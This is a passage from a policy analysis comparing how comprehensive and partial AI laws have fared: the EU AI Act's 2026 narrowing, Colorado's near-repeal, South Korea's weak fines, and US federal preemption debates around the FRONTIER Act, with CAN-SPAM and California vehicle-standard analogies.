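But the package also expanded the Act. It added the bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and gave the EU's AI Office more power over AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. On the day the bans started, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators can evidently expand a comprehensive law quickly when they agree on a new harm.

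The duties for general-purpose models, the part most relevant to frontier AI, stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### Why the European Union retreated

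According to the regulation, the delay was due to unfinished work. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but these were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on how far behind the authorities were. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement, which was due the previous August.

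Late standards are a credible explanation for the delay, but they don't explain why the law was also narrowed, for example by weakening the duty on staff training. Political pressure to help European industry probably mattered more for the narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents the package as part of a broader campaign to reduce burdens on business. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten such packages, in fields from farming to chemicals. The AI Act would probably have faced pressure for cuts even if its standards had been ready.

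A change of government explains less of the proposed delay. The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act and the one that proposed delaying it.

The Act's breadth contributed indirectly to the retreat. Rules that cover toys, lifts, hiring and credit need many technical standards and authorities in every member state, so more could be late. The general-purpose duties depended on fewer bodies. One EU office enforces them, and by July 2025 outside experts had finished a code of practice explaining how to comply. The parts of the Act that had to wait for many other bodies to finish their work seem to have been the easiest to postpone. That explains the retreat better than breadth alone, which should have affected the general-purpose duties too.

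### Whether the surviving European rules have force

The duties for frontier models could still remain in law but go unenforced. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began. The 2026 regulation calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

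The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 exposed another weakness. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the breach from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers in late August. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitored models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats the requests as a sign of active enforcement. That seems fair given that the office had held its powers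 for only three weeks, but requests for information come before any formal proceedings. Detecting false or incomplete answers will be a harder test for the office.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law fared much worse than the EU's. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The companies that built these systems and the organisations that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to assess the systems' effects and give people a way to appeal decisions.

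Polis had reservations when he signed the Act and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried in a special session in August 2025, but talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and users, so they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026. The Act also faced lawsuits.

On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new start date, Polis signed a replacement. It mainly requires that people be told when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them. The original Act had been law for almost two years without taking effect. The result was close to a repeal, although Colorado kept some regulation of automated decisions.

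Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both legislative chambers throughout, so a change of government cannot explain this. Federal pressure may have contributed, since Trump's executive order of December 2025 had criticised the Act. Unsettled details also mattered, as the failed talks on liability show.

Breadth is a more convincing explanation here than in Europe. The Act applied to employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and schools as well as technology companies, so a very large number of organisations had a reason to want changes, which partly explains why industry pressure was strong. Many of these organisations used AI systems they had bought and could not easily inspect. Still, we cannot tell from one state's experience whether a broad law with clearer rules on liability would have survived.

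The lesson only partly applies to frontier AI. Colorado's Act concerned automated decisions and would not have regulated frontier models as such, or the risk of a catastrophe. A frontier law usually covers a handful of developers, so most hospitals and landlords would have no reason to fight it. Supporters of a comprehensive frontier law can reasonably say that they don't want Colorado's kind of breadth.

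The danger of a late start date applies more directly to frontier AI laws. Colorado's opponents had two years to lobby against duties that had not yet helped anyone. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so their opponents also have time to lobby, whereas opponents of California's SB 53 had only about three months before it took effect.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed a comprehensive law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The vote was nearly unanimous. Legislators had been working on AI bills for years and merged many of them into the Act, so the political crisis did not produce it.

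The Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It both supports and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and providers of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and lending, must manage the risks. Developers of very large models have additional safety duties. The government's detailed rules set the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, the same as in most American frontier bills.

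But the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. The maximum fine is also only 30 million won (about $20,000), which a leading AI developer would hardly notice. The EU's maximum fine for such a developer is at least €15 million. The end of the grace period may therefore change little. The law could still influence companies that want to avoid a public dispute with the government, and officials can use the grace period to explain what they expect.

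Unfinished rules and industry pressure both help explain the grace period. The government published draft detailed rules only in November 2025, about ten weeks before the Act took effect, and startups complained that they had too little time to prepare. It is hard to attribute the grace period to Lee Jae-myung replacing Yoon as president in June 2025, because Lee's party already held the majority in the Assembly that passed the law, and his government kept the Act.

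The breadth of South Korea's Act probably made its detailed rules slower to write, since officials had to define high-impact systems in many fields. But breadth cannot explain the low maximum fine. That fine was in the Act from the beginning, so enforcement was weak before anyone retreated from the law.

### Whether half a comprehensive law is better than a partial rule

Supporters of comprehensive laws can reasonably reply that a law that loses half its provisions may still do more than a partial rule that survives whole. Even after the 2026 changes, the EU has binding duties for frontier models, an office to enforce them and the power to restrict a model. CSIS found that the EU's rules covered more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. But Illinois will require outside audits, while the text of the AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations.

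The Affordable Care Act, the American health law of 2010, supports the same reply. Scheffler (2024) examined what he calls its "ghosts", the important provisions that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed twice and then repealed in 2019 before anyone paid it. But the law's insurance marketplaces, subsidies and protections for people with existing illnesses survived, and a narrower law would probably have achieved less.

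Scheffler attributes the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo. Delaying a duty's start date, for example, can reduce opposition to the bill but also gives opponents time to remove the duty before it applies. The EU's high-risk rules now face that danger for at least another year.

It also matters which parts of a law survive. In December 2020 the US government began requiring its agencies to keep inventories of the AI they used. Gaikwad and colleagues describe how a 2024 memorandum added notice, a right to opt out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025, after Trump's return, kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. The inventories outlasted two changes of president, possibly because they require little of agencies. If comprehensive AI laws lose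 their most demanding duties first, they may end up much like disclosure laws.

The reply also applies to laws that have already passed, and a comprehensive bill is usually less likely to pass than a partial one. The illustrative model of choosing between the two bills values a comprehensive law at 1 and a partial law at 0.4. In that model, trying the comprehensive bill first scored 0.32, and starting with the partial bill scored 0.409.

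Now suppose that every comprehensive law eventually loses half its value. It is still worth 0.5, which is more than the partial law. But trying it first is now worth only 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16. Starting with the partial bill is worth:

0.14 × 0.5 + 0.224 + 0.045 × 0.5 ≈ 0.317

The partial-first strategy loses less because more than half of its value comes from the partial law itself. If partial laws also lost half their value, the two strategies would score about 0.205 and 0.16, the same ranking as without any retreat. Possible later cuts are therefore a reason not to try a comprehensive bill first only if comprehensive laws lose a larger share of their value than partial ones do. Colorado's experience and the American finding on complexity suggest that they might, but the EU's frontier duties have so far lost almost nothing. There is little evidence on partial laws for comparison, since SB 53,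 the oldest state frontier law, has been in force for less than a year.

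## How federal preemption changes the order of AI rules

Congress can preempt, or override, California's SB 53 and the other state laws on frontier models in two ways. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all.

Preemption can stop a sequence of laws partway. Illinois added audits to rules that California had written less than a year earlier. If Congress had already barred states from regulating AI, without setting any duties of its own, Illinois could not have added the audits. If Congress sets federal duties before it overrides the states, it can copy what they have already tried. Under floor preemption, which overrides only weaker state laws, states could keep adding stricter rules.

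Congress does not usually override state laws on a new technology without a federal replacement, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has mostly overridden state laws to prevent conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from effectively setting policy for the rest, or to draw on federal expertise. The first AI proposal would have overridden state AI laws without a federal replacement.

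### Attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Center for American Progress (2025) describes it as a nationwide ban with a narrow exemption for criminal laws, and says Senator Ted Cruz introduced a nearly identical version in the Senate. The moratorium would have put no federal duties in place of the state ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the year's main budget bill.

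Republican leaders tried again in November. Trump asked them to put a ban on state rules in the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill" (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

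Trump then turned to executive power, though a president cannot repeal state laws. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

This pressure affected state laws without a court ruling. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband money. Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The order slowed states down but didn't stop them, since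 Illinois enacted its frontier law during the same campaign.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the president could not do himself. Its legislative framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws, zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the plan would remove state laws where they mattered most and replace them with "essentially nothing".

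Congress was to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens", but Just Security pointed out that the Supreme Court has never made clear when a burden becomes undue.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), by June the White House was offering to support laws on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws. The offer did not include frontier rules.

The Great American AI Act, the House draft of 4 June, paired preemption with binding duties for frontier developers. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, and the duties would have expired at the same time. The freeze would have covered much more than laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office confirmed that it would block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, along with parts of the state's watermarking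 law.

Readers disagreed about how much the freeze would block. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping" preemption made it harmful overall. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, described the same clause as extremely narrow. Companies and states would probably end up in court over a clause that two specialists can read so differently. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that the leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

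### The FRONTIER Act's duties and emergency powers

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The narrower preemption won over some critics. Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June freeze, endorsed the bill.

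The bill's most ambitious duty applies to the very largest developers. A licensed verification organisation would check their compliance, as Illinois's auditors will mainly do, but would also judge whether their safety frameworks and safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems.

The test of adequacy is loose. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use the test to defend a considerable risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a disaster occurred.

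A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model. In an emergency the Secretary could act without warning the developer. The Secretary's order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. Developers could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days. They could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

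The bill would make these powers the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of June 2026, when the administration restricted two models under disputed authority, unless officials gave a different reason for acting.

### Section 9(b) and the gap before federal duties start

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. In its summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets. But those states could argue that the word "new" exempts laws they had already passed.

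States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. California could probably keep its whistleblower protections too, since they fall outside the three areas.

Read literally, section 9(b) also does not cover a ban on releasing unsafe models, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act. States might therefore lose the power to require a safety report but still be able to prohibit a release. A court could still find that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the federal Act.

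The bill would block fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would block them permanently because section 9(b) has no sunset clause. That section also has no delayed start, unlike most of the federal duties.

| Provision of the FRONTIER Act | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Ban on state obligations in the three areas | On enactment |
| Emergency orders | On enactment |
| Transparency report for each new model | On enactment |
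| Incident reports to the Commerce Department | When the department sets up a reporting system, due within 180 days |
| Safety frameworks, annual audits and registration | Within a year of enactment |
| Assessment by a licensed verification organisation | Within a year of the first licence |

For up to a year, a large developer might not have to follow a safety framework under either state or federal law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Congress could do this fairly easily by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

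### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption. State laws more protective than the bill would survive and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This version would remove most of the gap if a state duty counted as more protective until the matching federal duty started.

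Some comparisons would be easy. The bill requires most incident reports within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline would be preempted, while a state deadline of 48 hours would stand. But a state law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. Illinois's audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the federal audits would cover some with little more than $50 million over three years. If Illinois later made its audits much more rigorous, someone would have to decide whether tougher audits of fewer companies were more protective. Trahan had not released the bill's full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide.

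### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law sets out a sequence that OpenAI calls reverse federalism. States first develop and test frontier rules. Congress then adopts those rules as a foundation and adds federal evaluation. Finally, "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", Congress overrides state laws on the same risks.

Khan called the timing of preemption the plan's acute risk, even though on paper the plan avoids a gap by putting the federal duties before preemption. OpenAI described preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, definitions and assessors the federal duties would depend on. Congress can override a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the methods and assessors may take years to develop. If Congress treated the framework as "in place" once the statute passed, states would lose working laws while the federal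 system was still incomplete.

OpenAI wanted the government's testing centre to take on new responsibilities gradually and to begin mandatory evaluations only once it had enough expertise. But it did not say which parts of the federal system had to be working before preemption began. It also did not define "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins.

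The problem is smaller for some duties. Khan considers published safety frameworks the part of the plan closest to ready, because companies and states already have templates. Congress could reasonably replace state disclosure rules soon after passing its own, and leave states free to act on subjects where federal methods do not exist yet.

### The case for one national rulebook

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all fifty states. At a debate on 1 December 2026, he pointed to online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said such conflicts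 hurt smaller businesses most and might lead some to withdraw from difficult states.

CCIA has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about growth. It also covers state AI laws in general, and frontier laws are a small part of those. The three existing frontier laws share most of their definitions, so they are a poor example of a patchwork.

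A better argument for a national frontier rule is that developers release the same model everywhere. If California banned a model that Texas wanted, the developer might have to withhold or change it in both states, and Texans would have had no vote on the ban. Some Democrats accept this reasoning. In the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters of California, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill's uniform standards and contrasted them with a patchwork of state laws.

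### The case for keeping state laws

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each of the administration's attempts at preemption since December 2025. Its director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Congress would not need a special clause to settle conflicts between federal and state law, because courts already let federal law prevail when a company cannot obey both.

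Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument, since it takes its compute threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June freeze. At the December debate, he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The signers feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court against state laws it was not supposed to affect.

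Fiefia also said there that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving states to handle matters like fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This is close to the division in section 9(b), even though that section would block most of his own bill, which he plans to reintroduce in 2027. His position makes most sense if he means that states should regulate catastrophic risk until Congress does.

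### Leicht's proposed exchange

In autumn 2025, Leicht proposed that Congress pass narrow rules for frontier models and, in exchange, override a broader range of state AI laws. Safety advocates would get the federal duties they cared about most, and the industry would escape many state laws on other subjects.

Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, explains why both sides might accept a deal. AI was becoming more unpopular, so the industry could expect worse terms later. Delay could stop preemption but would not win frontier rules for safety advocates, who thought waiting would help them. As more voters worried about AI, politicians would pay more attention to jobs and children, and frontier safety specialists would have less influence within their own coalition. Leicht therefore thought even a victory with serious drawbacks might be better for them than postponement.

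So far, advocates who refused to make a deal on preemption have seen the proposed terms improve. Federal proposals moved from imposing no duties to the FRONTIER Act, and then to a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. In the meantime, Illinois enacted its audit requirement, which a broad freeze on state laws in December 2025 would probably have prevented.

In July 2026 Leicht called the FRONTIER Act "actually worth going for". It offered frontier duties in return for narrow preemption, which was a better deal for safety advocates than the original exchange. But no federal frontier duties have become law, and a deal in 2025 might have put some in force before the Hugging Face breach. Leicht's warning could also still come true if the new Congress passes popular laws on data centres and children and leaves frontier models for later.

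### The CAN-SPAM Act

Congress faced a similar choice over unwanted email in 2003. More than 30 states had passed spam laws, and in September California enacted one of the strictest. It would have banned commercial email sent without the recipient's consent and let people sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect the same day California's spam law would have. It overrode most state spam laws, except for rules against false or deceptive messages. Companies could email anyone until the person asked them to stop, but they had to identify themselves honestly and provide a working way to opt out. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue violators, but ordinary recipients could not.

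There was no gap between the state and federal rules, and honest companies got nearly uniform rules. But spam kept growing for several years, and by the end of the decade security firms estimated that it made up more than 80 per cent of email. Filters did more than the law to keep it out of inboxes. California's law might not have done much better, since many spammers hid their identities or worked from abroad.

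The effect on later legislation is clearer. States could not test whether requiring consent worked, and more than twenty years later Congress has not required it. Canada began requiring it in 2014. The early federal rule has stayed in place, as critics of weak first laws would expect. Courts also spent years deciding which state laws counted as rules against deception, which suggests even a short preemption clause with a clear exception can produce a lot of litigation.

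### California's vehicle standards

California began regulating car exhaust with 1966 models, two years before the first federal standards applied. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles but let California seek a waiver, because it had started early and Los Angeles had unusually bad smog. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt standards identical to California's, so carmakers faced at most two sets of standards instead of fifty.

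Under this arrangement, standards tightened in stages. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted California dozens of waivers, more than a dozen states adopted California's rules, and federal standards often followed. For example, California passed a law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and the federal government adopted similar standards in 2010. Carmakers and regulators could see that a stricter rule was workable before it applied to the whole country.

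The 1977 changes also dealt with laws that are stricter in some respects and looser in others. California's standards need only be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so the state can accept a weaker limit on one pollutant in exchange for a stronger limit on another. Trahan could use the same test for state AI laws.

However, a waiver depends on who controls Washington. The EPA refused one for California's greenhouse gas rules under President George W. Bush and granted it under President Barack Obama. Trump's first administration withdrew California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and Biden's restored it. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress cancelling three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued. A floor written into the statute, which states could exceed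 without federal permission, would be harder for a hostile administration to remove.

A car manufacturer can sell a cleaner version in California and another elsewhere, but a frontier developer would find it hard to train a model differently for each state. The strictest state's rules on development would therefore often apply nationwide, which also helps the industry's case. Trahan's floor would let any number of states write such rules. Congress could borrow the 1977 compromise and let states choose between the federal standard and one stricter alternative. New York and Illinois would lose less from this than the industry would gain, because they already took most of their definitions from California.
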